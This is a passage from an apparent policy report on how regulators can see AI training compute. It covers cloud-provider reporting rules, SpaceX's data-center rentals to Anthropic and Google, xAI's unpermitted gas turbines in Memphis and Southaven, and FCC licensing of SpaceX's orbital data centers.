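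Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. American banks had reporting duties from 1972, but for over a decade regulators did not enforce them and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Reporting and customers' efforts to avoid it then both rose sharply.

The scheme barely addresses in-house computing. Egan and Heim write that it "could be desirable" for large technology companies to monitor their internal use and keep records in line with the scheme, but they leave the details to further research. They also think the government would probably need new legal authority to extend the scheme to internal use.

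Some parts would transfer easily. A company can log its own chip-hours, compare them with a threshold and state the purpose of a large run. The identity check has no purpose without a customer, and a duty to report suspicious customers would require the company to report itself. The remaining rules would be a useful reporting duty on the developer, but someone else would have to check the reports, as with any self-reporting.

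### Foreign customers and domestic training in US law

American rules have dealt separately with foreigners who rent American computers and with American companies that train powerful models. Cloud providers have had a role mainly in the rules on foreign renters.

In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign account holders, because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added a requirement that providers report foreign customers that trained very capable models. In January 2024 the department proposed one rule to carry out both orders. Providers would have had to find out which customers were foreign, verify who they were, and report any large training run that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department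 could also have restricted access for particular foreigners or countries. The proposal therefore included elements of seeing, checking and stopping, but an American developer would only have had to show that it was American.

For domestic training, Executive Order 14110 put reporting duties on developers and the owners of computing clusters rather than on cloud providers. Developers had to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the measures protecting the resulting models, and the models' safety test results. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations a second, roughly 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips depending on how one counts.

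The cluster duty is the most interesting precedent for vertical integration because it applied to whoever had the machines, even a company with no landlord and no customers. Colossus, with more than 220,000 chips, would almost certainly have been over the limit. However, the duty relied on the owner's own report, and the order created no outside check on it.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring the domestic reports every quarter. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before the department had finished either this rule or the one on foreign customers. The revocation removed the basis for the domestic duties and for the duty to report foreign customers' training runs. Trump's 2021 order remained in force, so the department could still require identity checks, but it appears never to have issued a final rule.

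The main addition since then also concerns foreigners. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Earlier export controls covered the chips, but a Chinese developer could still rent them in a third country without importing any.

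Egan and Heim had described that gap in 2023, but they recommended identity checks and targeted refusals, because renting a chip, unlike exporting it, lets the provider cut off access at any time. They thought a blanket ban on renting to Chinese customers would cost American providers business and push China towards its own technology. The new rule regulates the chips instead, though a data center operator will presumably have to know its customers well to tell whether it needs a licence.

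The rule does suggest that restricting access to computing can harm a developer. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), reports from unnamed sources that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centers. A company has reasons to exaggerate such harm, but it is believable that losing access would slow its releases.

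None of this helps with an American company that trains a model in Tennessee. Congress has not replaced the 2023 duties, and state laws such as California's put their reporting duties on developers. No general federal rule would require an American cloud provider to tell anyone if it noticed an American customer starting the largest training run in history. The sceptics are therefore mostly right that, for domestic training, regulators had little to lose in law. But investigators with a subpoena can get a provider's records without relying on the developer's files, and they lose that option when a developer moves its training in-house, regardless of the reporting rules.

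### SpaceX as landlord to its rivals

SpaceX is also a large cloud provider. It built Colossus in 2024 to train Grok, but Grok did not need all of the chips there. Fortune (2026) cites an analyst's estimate that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year when Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. Anthropic, meanwhile, had too few chips. In Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says usage and revenue grew 80-fold on an annualized basis early in the year, when the company had planned for tenfold growth.

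The deal initially covered all of the original Colossus and later grew. Willison (2026) reproduces the main terms from SpaceX's prospectus. The number of chips comes from a revised prospectus quoted in *SpaceX*, an article in the newsletter robonomics. The Google terms come from Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) and from Particle News, a news aggregator.

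| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | About 325,000 | About 110,000 |
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| End date | May 2029 | June 2029 |
| Early exit | Either side, on 90 days' notice | Either side, on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026; Google sooner if SpaceX delivered late |

These terms imply that Google pays about $8,400 per chip per month and Anthropic about $3,800, most likely because Google gets newer chips. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reports that Google's chips are mainly in Colossus II and that the original Colossus has a mix of chip generations.

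The contracts are also less firm than their headline values of nearly $45 billion and about $30 billion suggest. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, points out that the notice periods limit what each customer has to pay. By that reasoning, Google is committed to about six months, or some $5.5 billion, and Anthropic, at any moment, to about three months, or $3.75 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports only $14.1 billion in contracted sales from the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter, probably because the accounts leave out much of what customers can still cancel.

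#### What SpaceX can see

SpaceX knows who its tenants are and which chips they have, and because it operates the buildings, it can also measure power and network traffic. Its invoices are less useful than usual for measuring computation, because the monthly fee is the same whether the chips are busy or idle. A regulator would need SpaceX's operating data to learn how much Anthropic computes.

Those data could at least settle whether Anthropic is using Colossus as it said it would. *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) reports that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of computing, wrote that the company would use it for inference. If Anthropic instead began a large training run there without saying so, the steady load and the drop in outside traffic would probably reveal it. Egan and Heim's scheme would not have helped much with monitoring inference, since it covers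 model development and leaves inference for later work. Heim and colleagues include inference, reasoning that the amount of computing indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast.

The same data are commercially sensitive. The load on a developer's inference machines follows demand for its products, so SpaceX may be able to see changes in a competitor's sales before investors can. The contracts may well forbid SpaceX from using the information this way, but outsiders would struggle to detect a breach.

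The models themselves are a more serious matter. A chip has to hold a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it up, to answer a request, so Anthropic's weights have to be on machines in a competitor's building. Google's contract says that Google keeps ownership of its models and data, which would help it in court but wouldn't physically stop anyone from copying them. Google and Anthropic have to rely on encryption, access controls and SpaceX's interest in keeping two very large customers.

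#### Whether SpaceX's power to stop service helps the public

In some respects SpaceX looks like a good gatekeeper. It has no loyalty to Anthropic, and it controls enough chips that Anthropic would struggle to replace them quickly.

But a competitor, though independent, is not impartial. SpaceX gains when Anthropic stumbles, whether or not Anthropic has done anything wrong. According to its prospectus, SpaceX wanted flexible contracts because they allow "reallocation of the capacity for our own internal initiatives if needed". SpaceX might well give notice because Grok had become popular, and it could also threaten to give notice to get a higher price. Neither has anything to do with safety, and if SpaceX did accuse a tenant of misconduct, a regulator would have to question its motive.

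SpaceX also has a strong financial reason to keep its tenants even if they misbehave. At the full rate, Anthropic pays $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. Cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the AI division's $2.56 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

Ninety days is far too long in an emergency. If a model were helping people attack hospitals, the government would want it shut off within hours. SpaceX could do that because it runs the machines, but a regulator would need the legal power to order it. With that power, the regulator could also order Anthropic directly to shut the model off. An order to SpaceX would mainly be useful if Anthropic refused to comply or had lost control of the model, and even then the model could keep running on chips Anthropic rents from other companies.

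So the public benefits more from SpaceX's records than from its right to end the contract. Some of the information in those records is already public because SpaceX had to describe the contracts to investors, but The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* notes that SpaceX's filing does not name one of the buyers.

In May 2026, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, on the same campus as some of its tenants' chips. A regulator could ask both Anthropic and SpaceX about Anthropic's use of the site, but could ask only SpaceX about Grok 5. The rental contracts still help a little, since subtracting the chips promised to tenants from the total gives a rough limit on how many SpaceX has kept for its own work, including Grok.

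### The security case for in-house computing

The best argument for a developer to run its own data centers is that fewer outsiders can then reach its model weights. A thief who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it and without any safeguards the developer built around it, and nobody can get the copy back. If the model can find flaws in software or help design a pathogen, the public has as much reason as the developer to want the weights kept secure.

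Renting computing gives more people a chance to steal or leak a developer's model weights. The provider's technicians can enter the building, its administrators manage the hardware, and other customers may use machines on the same network. Renting also divides responsibility for security. If the provider looks after the building and network while the customer looks after software and staff, each may assume the other has dealt with a weakness. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a careful customer of a careful provider was probably safe from most opportunistic attackers, but that the usual measures were "almost certainly inadequate" against well-resourced experts such as state-backed hackers. A developer that owns its data center can close the site to everyone else, choose hardware with security in mind, put one person in charge of all of it, and avoid storing its most valuable asset with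 a competitor.

This argument is good but assumes that the developer is good at security. Heim and colleagues also say that many customers could not match a large provider's basic protection. Big providers spread the cost of guards and specialists over thousands of clients, and some handle classified government data. A young company that builds a data center in four months may have fewer outsiders in the building but weaker security. In-house computing also doesn't protect the weights from the developer's own employees, who already have access to them. Computing in-house probably makes a very capable developer safer and an average one less safe.

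The argument also doesn't justify secrecy about the amount of computing. Counting chip-hours requires no access to weights, code or data, which is why Egan and Heim built their scheme on it. A developer could keep every outsider away from its model and still send a regulator a monthly record of how many chips ran, for how long and for what broad purpose. Some caution is reasonable with detailed readings from individual chips, which could reveal something about the data they process, but monthly totals are much less of a risk.

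Better technology may weaken the security case for owning a data center. In *confidential computing*, the chip keeps a customer's data encrypted or sealed off while working on it, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. It could also let a customer prove facts about a training run, such as what type of data went into it, without showing anyone the data. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that this would need further development before it could work for oversight. If confidential computing comes to work at the scale of a large training run, a developer could rent chips without trusting the cloud provider with its model weights, and would have one less reason to own the data center.

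## Electricity: what utilities reveal and what on-site power plants hide

A developer that trains models in its own data center has no cloud provider counting its chip-hours, but it still needs a lot of electricity. A developer that buys power from a utility must request it well in advance, which produces a series of documents, some of them public. One that builds its own power plant skips most of that paperwork and deals with different officials, who care mainly about air pollution. xAI has done this twice, in Memphis and in Southaven, and the two sites show fairly well how much outsiders can still learn.

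### How a data center gets power from the grid

The developer starts by sending the utility a connection request. The request lists the site, the data center's maximum power draw and a timetable for reaching it, since large sites usually fill up over several years. Utilities normally keep these requests confidential.

The utility's engineers then do a load study. They add the data center to a computer model of the network, simulate a very hot afternoon and the loss of a major line, and look for equipment that would overload. They list the lines, transformers and substations the utility would have to build, with costs and dates. Large transformers can take years to arrive, so the study often determines when the data center can open.

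Most customers pay under a tariff, a public list of prices and conditions that a regulator has approved. A very large data center may sign a special contract instead, with a minimum payment and a schedule for increasing its demand. State regulators often review these contracts, but they may let the companies keep the price or the customer's name out of the public version.

If a utility needs a new power plant to serve a customer, it usually has to justify the plant in a public proceeding, where consumer groups can question its witnesses. In October 2024, Entergy Louisiana asked its regulator to approve three gas plants totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, largely to serve one data center in Richland Parish. Meta announced its Hyperion campus there in December. Anyone who read the regulator's file could have learned the project's rough size and location more than a month earlier.

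Memphis's publicly owned utility buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation whose board has to approve new loads above 100 megawatts. The board approved 150 megawatts for xAI in November 2024, so the size of xAI's grid supply became public even though its contract did not.

| Document | What it tells an outsider | Usual timing | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
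| Connection request | Site, peak demand, timetable | Years before full power | The utility; regulators if they ask |
| Load study | New equipment needed, earliest opening date | Months after the request | The utility and grid operator; large new lines appear in public plans |
| Tariff or contract | Minimum payment, growth in demand | Before the connection opens | Tariffs are public, contracts only in part |
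| Regulator's file | Why the utility needs new plants or lines | A year or more before they open | The public, with some details removed |
| Meter readings | Actual use, often hour by hour | After the site opens | The utility and the customer |

A utility can delay a data center by taking a long time to connect it, and may also be able to curtail the site once it is running. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, defines curtailment as a temporary reduction in electricity production or use that relieves stress on the grid.

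American utilities generally have a duty to serve everyone in their territory on equal terms. A utility can make a customer wait because the network is full, cut its supply in an emergency or disconnect it for not paying. It can't normally refuse to supply electricity because it thinks the customer's AI model is dangerous. A government that wanted utilities to act as gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense would have to give them that authority by law.

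### What replaces the utility's paperwork

A site with no grid connection has no connection request, load study or regulator's file, and only the developer has the meter readings. If a site buys part of its power from a utility, these documents exist only for that part.

The best substitute is the air-pollution permit. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a company generally needs a permit before it builds a plant that could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. The application lists the turbines and their expected emissions, and the state must let the public comment on it. An outsider can look up each turbine model's capacity and add up the megawatts. Permit applications are more open to the public than connection requests, which outsiders rarely see.

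States can make air permits less informative by letting applicants keep details secret. In 2025 Fundamental Data applied for an air permit for a gas plant meant to power a data center in Tucker County, West Virginia. The company blacked out much of the public application, and the state's environmental agency accepted this.

Gas pipeline records are a second source. Companies need FERC's approval for major new interstate pipelines, and interstate pipeline operators post the volumes they have scheduled at each delivery point. A simple gas turbine burns roughly 10 million British thermal units (Btu, the American unit for the heat in fuel) to produce a megawatt-hour. A 500-megawatt plant at full output would therefore need about 120,000 million Btu a day, and a delivery of half that amount would suggest it was producing about 250 megawatts on average. The method works only if the plant has its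 own delivery point. If it buys gas from a local utility, the posted volumes combine its consumption with that of the utility's other customers.

The federal Energy Information Administration also surveys power plants of one megawatt or more and publishes their location, equipment and start dates. The survey covers only sites that can draw power from the grid or deliver power to it. It should therefore include a plant that backs up a grid connection, but the owner of a plant on a completely isolated site need not report it.

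### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI began leasing the Colossus site in Memphis in March 2024. By August it had 16 gas turbines there with a total capacity of about 105 megawatts, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which the civil rights organization filed in a later lawsuit over Southaven. xAI had not applied for an air permit before it started them. By the end of March 2025 the site had 35 turbines and 421 megawatts, well over twice what TVA's board had approved from the grid.

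That spring the mayor of Memphis said only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. Environmental lawyers then published thermal photographs showing heat from 33. In July the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines, with a limit of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

By then xAI was planning a second plant a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus II. On July 29, 2025, four days after an email from xAI, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told the company it would not need permits for turbines there. To qualify, each turbine had to stay on a flatbed trailer, which made it "mobile", and leave within 12 months, which made it temporary.

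Describing the turbines as "mobile" was the weak point, because federal standards treat a turbine as stationary unless it propels itself while working. Canary Media's *Elon Musk's xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers* quotes the provision that a stationary turbine may sit on a vehicle "for portability".

#### Counting from the air

The NAACP's lawyers established how many turbines xAI had by combining photographs with paperwork. On October 31, 2025, a photographer flew over Southaven with an ordinary camera and a thermal one. The ordinary pictures show 18 turbines. A running turbine's exhaust is very hot, so the lawyers could tell from the thermal pictures that at least nine were running. They could also tell the models apart by their stacks, which are round on one model and rectangular on another.

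Identifying the turbine models made it possible to calculate the plant's capacity. When the site reached 27 turbines, the complaint listed 14 units of 13 megawatts, four of 22 and nine of 25, which adds up to 495 megawatts.

Thermal pictures are better at showing that a turbine is on than at measuring how much power it produces, and they capture only a single moment. Five days after the October 31 flight, xAI's environmental consultant told the state that all the units of the two main models were operating. The nine turbines that looked cold during the flight may have been off that day or started later, so "at least nine" was the right wording.

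The consultant's emails to the state, which the NAACP attached to its complaint, show that the agency had been receiving counts since August. So an outside company was reporting on xAI's power plant even though xAI supplied its own electricity. But xAI employed the consultant, and a permit application would have made similar information public without a lawsuit.

| Date | Turbines in Southaven | Evidence |
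|---|---|---|
| August 18, 2025 | 3 | Consultant's email |
| October 31, 2025 | 18, at least 9 running | Aerial and thermal photographs |
| January 3, 2026 | At least 27 | Aerial photographs |
| April 14, 2026 | 33 | NAACP's request for a court order |
| May 2, 2026 | 46 | State agency's count of additions |
| July 2026 | 69 | Company's removal plan |

The later counts show how quickly a satellite image goes out of date. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* reports that an image from April 7 confirmed at least 27 turbines, but that the NAACP alleged xAI had added six more by April 14, the day the group filed its complaint. The state told Canary Media that xAI had added 19 between March 25 and May 2. Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpacexAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order* puts the final count at 69.

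#### The permits that followed

MZX Tech, the xAI subsidiary that owns the Southaven plant, applied for a permit, but for a different set of turbines. The public first saw the draft permit on January 16, 2026, more than five months after the first turbines arrived. The NAACP complains in its *Letter of Protest on Election Day hearing* (2026) that the comment period was due to close on February 17, the day of the public hearing.

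The state issued the permit in March. It covers 41 turbines that can generate 1.2 gigawatts, and allows 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. By the NAACP's estimate, the 27 temporary turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year while generating less than half as much power. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports that xAI estimated in its application that the plant could emit more than six million tons of greenhouse gases a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), which represents opponents of the plant, announced an appeal against the permit in April.

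The permit did not legalize the temporary turbines, which kept running. In January the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ruled that turbines like these need permits before they can run. Drone footage in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* shows some of them operating nearly two weeks after the ruling.

On July 30, two days before the first turbines reached 12 months on the site, the state and the company agreed on a timetable for removing them. Benzinga's *SpaceXAI Agrees To Pull Temporary Turbines Near Memphis* (2026) says that removals could begin in August 2026 and that all the mobile turbines had to be gone by July 2027. A 12-month limit had been a condition of the exemption, but the state let 13 turbines stay longer, three of them for up to five more months. The company had asked for more time because its permanent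 turbines were late, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*.

SpaceX seems likely to repeat the arrangement elsewhere. E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* reports that SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell told President Trump that xAI will develop its own primary power for "every additional data center as well".

#### The lawsuits

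The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026, under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce the law. The group asked for pollution controls, penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, and an order to stop the turbines until they had permits. On May 6 it asked the court to stop the turbines while the case continued.

In its reply, the company said that suddenly losing this power would make Grok largely stop working, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026). The company had a strong incentive to exaggerate because it was trying to keep the turbines on, and with time it could presumably have moved Grok to other machines. Still, a court order about air pollution could apparently have shut down most of a major AI service, at least temporarily.

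In June the Department of Justice sided with xAI, asking to join the case and have it dismissed. The Defense Department said in a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) that a government version of Grok "provides critical support" to the military, which had used it in attacks on Iran. A government that depends on a model may be reluctant to let anyone shut off the model's power supply.

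Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the case but could not end it. She reasoned that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments "decline to enforce the Clean Air Act" (Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). Within days, the Department of Justice filed a claim asking the court to declare that the government does have the power to end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

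On October 30 Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and that the court did not have to follow the state agency's view (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She had not yet decided whether xAI had broken the law, and in late October the state agency maintained that the turbines complied with its rules.

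The rulings matter for information as well as pollution, because plaintiffs whose case survives a motion to dismiss can usually demand documents from the defendant. The NAACP could ask for records of fuel purchases and each turbine's running hours, which together would nearly replace a utility's meter readings. SpaceX and xAI are resisting such demands in a separate suit over the plant's noise. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reports that the companies argue several of the claims do not justify making them hand over evidence.

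A citizen suit is slow, however. The NAACP had to give notice in February, filed in April and learned only at the end of October that its case could go ahead. In that time, the number of turbines more than doubled. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, a law firm analysis from before the rulings, observed that a win for the plaintiffs would confirm that private enforcement can go ahead despite a state agency's approval. Private enforcement gives outsiders some leverage over a developer that generates its own power, provided they have lawyers and can show that the plant harms them.

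### New rules for large loads and off-grid plants

FERC's recent decisions mostly add information about data centers that connect to the grid. In December 2025, FERC told PJM, the country's largest grid operator, to write transparent rules for large customers next to power plants, according to the commission's *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026). FERC (2026) calls these customers co-located loads if they connect on the plant's side of the point where it joins the grid. Without such rules, an outsider who looked only at the grid might see a power plant delivering less than before and not know why.

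Under the PJM order, these customers can agree to limit how much they draw from the grid, which gives the grid operator a record of at least one figure for their demand. The order also gives the operator some power to delay them. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains that an existing power plant can't divert capacity from the grid to a private customer until the upgrades needed for reliability are in service.

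In June 2026 FERC sent orders to all six regional grid operators it regulates. According to the utility accountant Russ Hissom, the orders cover users of 20 megawatts or more, giving them faster connections and charging them a larger share of the upgrade costs. The law firm Willkie notes in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) that the orders impose no single national tariff, so what outsiders can learn will depend on the rules each operator writes.

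The orders may also help indirectly, because a developer that can get a grid connection quickly has less reason to build its own plant. But they don't cover most of Texas or TVA's territory, which includes Memphis. They also don't apply to a plant with no connection to the interstate grid.

Texas passed its own law on large loads, Senate Bill 6, in 2025. It applies mainly to new customers of 75 megawatts or more and requires them to disclose more information, though mostly to utilities and the grid operator rather than the public. A customer must disclose whether it has made a similar request elsewhere in the state that could lead it to change or drop this one, which helps planners avoid counting one data center several times. It must also give details of large backup generators and get the state regulator's approval before connecting behind certain existing power plants.

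The Texas law also strengthens the power to stop a data center. The grid operator can require new large customers to cut their demand or switch to backup generators when the grid is close to an emergency. This authority is meant to prevent blackouts, so it would not cover a data center that was training a dangerous model while the grid had plenty of electricity. A data center that never asks for a grid connection avoids nearly all of these duties.

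Laws that exempt off-grid power suppliers from some rules also reduce what the public can learn about them. Under a 2025 New Hampshire law, a company that sells electricity through a system with no connection to the grid is not a public utility. It must still obey environmental law, but it does not have to file its prices and plans with the utility regulator. A 2025 West Virginia law stops counties from applying their own zoning and noise rules to data centers and the small private grids that serve them, which removes hearings where residents might have learned what a company was building.

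These exemptions matter most when one company runs the power plant and another runs the data center. A developer that generates power only for itself often isn't a utility under state law anyway, because it sells no electricity. New Hampshire's law therefore changes little about what a fully integrated developer has to reveal, but it reduces what regulators can learn from the outside suppliers that other developers still use.

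### What an inspector can learn from megawatts

Legislators wrote these rules to keep rates fair, prevent blackouts and limit pollution. Officials can do all of that without knowing what the computers are for.

Even with perfect electricity records for Colossus II, outsiders could not separate Grok's share from that of SpaceX's tenants. Generating capacity can also exceed use, since a developer may install spare turbines in case others fail. Estimating training compute from megawatts requires further evidence about the chips.

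An inspector first needs to know size and timing, because nobody can ask useful questions about a training run without knowing that the data center exists, roughly how large it is and who operates it. This argument is persuasive because power plants are hard to hide. In Southaven, neighbors and lawyers used a hired plane and some government emails to work out the capacity of a private power plant without the owner's help. An inspector with legal powers could have done the same in a week.

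On-site generation mainly deprives outsiders of advance warning. MZX Tech bought the Southaven land in July 2025, the first turbines arrived on August 1, and at least nine were running by the end of October. A utility connection of that size would normally have taken years and required a request and a study long before the first chip was switched on. The air permit should have provided a similar warning, since the law requires it before construction. But the state's exemption let xAI build first and publish later, so an inspector relying on public documents would have learned about the site at about the same time as people close enough to hear it.

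## Rockets and satellites: what licences reveal about data centers in orbit

A data center in orbit has no grid connection, gas turbines or neighbors who might notice the noise. According to the technology news site Notebookcheck, SpaceX counts freedom from zoning permits among the advantages. SpaceX still needs federal licences to launch and operate its satellites, and the most detailed application is public. Outsiders can learn from it how many satellites SpaceX wants, how heavy they are and how high they will fly, but not what the chips on board will compute, because none of the licensing agencies asks for that.

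### How much computing, and when

SpaceX calls its planned orbital data centers Starmind. The first model, AI1, uses a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that links 72 AI chips, as Riley (2026) reports in *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*. According to Notebookcheck, AI1 uses about 120 kilowatts for computing on average. Each satellite is therefore roughly equivalent to one rack. To match the 1.4 gigawatts it had on the ground in mid-2026, SpaceX would need about 11,700 satellites, more than all the Starlink satellites it was operating in March.

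Whether SpaceX builds them in such numbers depends mostly on the price of launch. The most useful public estimates are in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, which the research group Forethought published in May 2026. It put the going price at about $1,500 per kilogram. SpaceX has told regulators that a satellite for the lower orbits weighs three tonnes, so launching one would cost $4.5 million at that price. Forethought estimates that 120 kilowatts of computing hardware costs about $3.1 million, so launch would currently cost more than the hardware.

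At $100 per kilogram, the launch would cost $300,000. Forethought finds that a gigawatt of data center capacity would then cost about as much over five years in orbit ($35.0 billion) as on the ground with grid power ($37.6 billion). Energy costs less in orbit because a solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much electricity as the same panel at a good site on the ground. But nobody can replace a failed chip in orbit, and Forethought assumes that a satellite fleet loses about 9% of its computing capacity each year.

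To reach $100, SpaceX would have to fly both stages of each Starship about ten times. When Forethought made its estimates, SpaceX had reused a booster but had never caught or reflown the upper stage. In Forethought's slow scenario, SpaceX launches about four gigawatts of computing in 2031. By comparison, forecasts for new data centers on the ground run to perhaps 100 gigawatts by 2030. Forethought expects no meaningful share of computing to be in orbit before 2030 but thinks much of the computing companies build in the 2030s could go there. All of this assumes that AI does not transform the economy first, and the dates are less reliable if it does.

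SpaceX's own dates are earlier and less settled. In June it expected to deploy its first AI satellites no earlier than 2028. Riley reports that Musk now thinks AI1 could reach orbit in the third quarter of 2027. Via Satellite (2026) notes that SpaceX has also warned investors that the whole plan may never be profitable.

Forethought also expects the links between satellites to be too slow for training large models, at least early on, so the satellites would mostly run finished ones. Regulators worried about the training of a dangerous new model can therefore probably concentrate on Memphis and Southaven for the rest of this decade, but those concerned about where finished models run and who could switch them off have reason to look at orbit sooner.

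### What each agency asks

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, asks where debris would fall if the rocket failed, requires insurance and reviews the payload. Under rules it adopted in 2020, the applicant must state the payload's owner, function, size, weight, orbit, hazardous materials and intended operations, and whether it encrypts its data. The FAA can object on grounds of public safety, national security, foreign policy or international obligations. It can also approve a class of payloads at once, so a company that launches near-identical satellites every week doesn't have to describe each batch. The function and intended operations are the most relevant to AI, but "AI computing" would presumably be a sufficient answer.

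The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the satellite's radio. Over the years it has added other conditions to that licence, most importantly that the operator have a plan for avoiding collisions and disposing of dead satellites.

The FCC then submits the frequencies to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that keeps a global register of them to help countries avoid interfering with each other's signals. Finally, the State Department enters the satellite in the American register of space objects and notifies the UN. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, the notice covers the date and place of launch, basic details of the orbit and the satellite's "general function". American entries tend to describe the function in a stock phrase about practical uses such as weather or communications, so a data center could be listed in the same words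 as a television satellite.

| Permission or filing | Who handles it | Main questions | Anything on AI workloads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch licence | FAA | Danger to people on the ground, insurance | No |
| Payload review | FAA, with other agencies | Owner, function, weight, orbit, hazards, encryption | Only "function" in general terms |
| Radio licence | FCC | Frequencies, orbits, debris, disposal | No |
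| Frequency filing | FCC, for the ITU | Frequencies, orbits, antennas | No |
| Registration | State Department, for the UN | Launch, orbit, general function | No |

In the spring of 2026 the FCC sent SpaceX a list of questions about the Starmind application. It could have asked about the computing, but its questions concern radio use, orbits, fuel, debris and disposal. SpaceX (2026) answered in a letter on May 29. The letter mentions the satellites' work only once, when SpaceX says, as an example of backup radio use, that it might send down AI results for users before disposing of a satellite. The original application names no processor types, according to Converge Digest's *SpaceX FCC filings outline orbital AI data centers built on optical mesh*.

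Even so, SpaceX's answers about debris are useful for estimating computing power. To let the FCC judge the risk of collision, SpaceX gave the satellite's total area as 800 square meters, including 100 for the body and radiators. The other 700 or so are solar panels, which receive roughly 950 kilowatts of sunlight in orbit. If the panels turn a fifth of that into electricity, they produce 190 kilowatts. The published figure of 120 kilowatts of computing for AI1 is therefore believable, since that leaves enough power for everything else on board.

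The original application looks more optimistic. In its scenario, as described by Converge Digest, each tonne of satellite delivers 100 kilowatts of computing, so launching a million tonnes a year would add 100 gigawatts. A three-tonne satellite with 120 kilowatts delivers 40 kilowatts per tonne. To add 100 gigawatts a year, SpaceX would have to get two and a half times as much computing power from each tonne or launch two and a half times as many tonnes.

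Outsiders can also count the satellites. The US military publishes a catalogue of most of the objects it tracks in orbit, and SpaceX posts the predicted positions of its Starlink satellites about once an hour so that other operators can avoid them. Anyone with an internet connection could count Starmind satellites and multiply by 120 kilowatts per satellite to get a fair upper limit on the power used for SpaceX's computing in orbit. To count turbines in Southaven, by contrast, the NAACP's lawyers had to hire a plane.

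### The Starmind order

SpaceX applied to the FCC on January 30, 2026, days before it acquired xAI. The FCC's Space Bureau approved the application on November 25 in order DA 26-1273. The agency called it the first American authorization for a constellation of data centers in space. The order allows up to one million satellites in six shells, or bands of altitude, between 500 and 1,002 kilometers.

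The approval is for one million satellites, but at most a fifth of them have an approved debris plan. Riley reports that the bureau accepted SpaceX's plan only for satellites below 600 kilometers. Four of the six shells are higher, and SpaceX must apply to modify the licence and submit a final plan before using them. The two lower shells hold at most 199,880 satellites, according to the table in SpaceX's May letter.

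Thin air slows satellites in low orbits, so altitude affects how long a dead satellite stays up. SpaceX calculates that one at 550 to 585 kilometers would fall out of orbit within two years. Higher up it would take much longer, and SpaceX wants permission to move some of the higher satellites to other orbits around the Earth or Sun instead of letting them burn up in the atmosphere. The bureau put off a decision on that request because it lacked information.

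A fifth of a million satellites would still provide 24 gigawatts, about 17 times what SpaceX had on the ground in mid-2026, so it will be years before the missing approval holds SpaceX back. But SpaceX will have to file more documents with the FCC before it can build most of the constellation.

#### The deadlines

The FCC normally requires an operator to launch half of a constellation within six years and all of it within nine, and to post a bond that rises from one to five million dollars. These rules discourage companies from holding frequencies they don't use. In its *Waiver Requests* (2026), SpaceX asked for an exemption from both the deadlines and the bond. It argued that a system using radio only as a backup, with no right to protection from interference, could not keep others from using the same frequencies.

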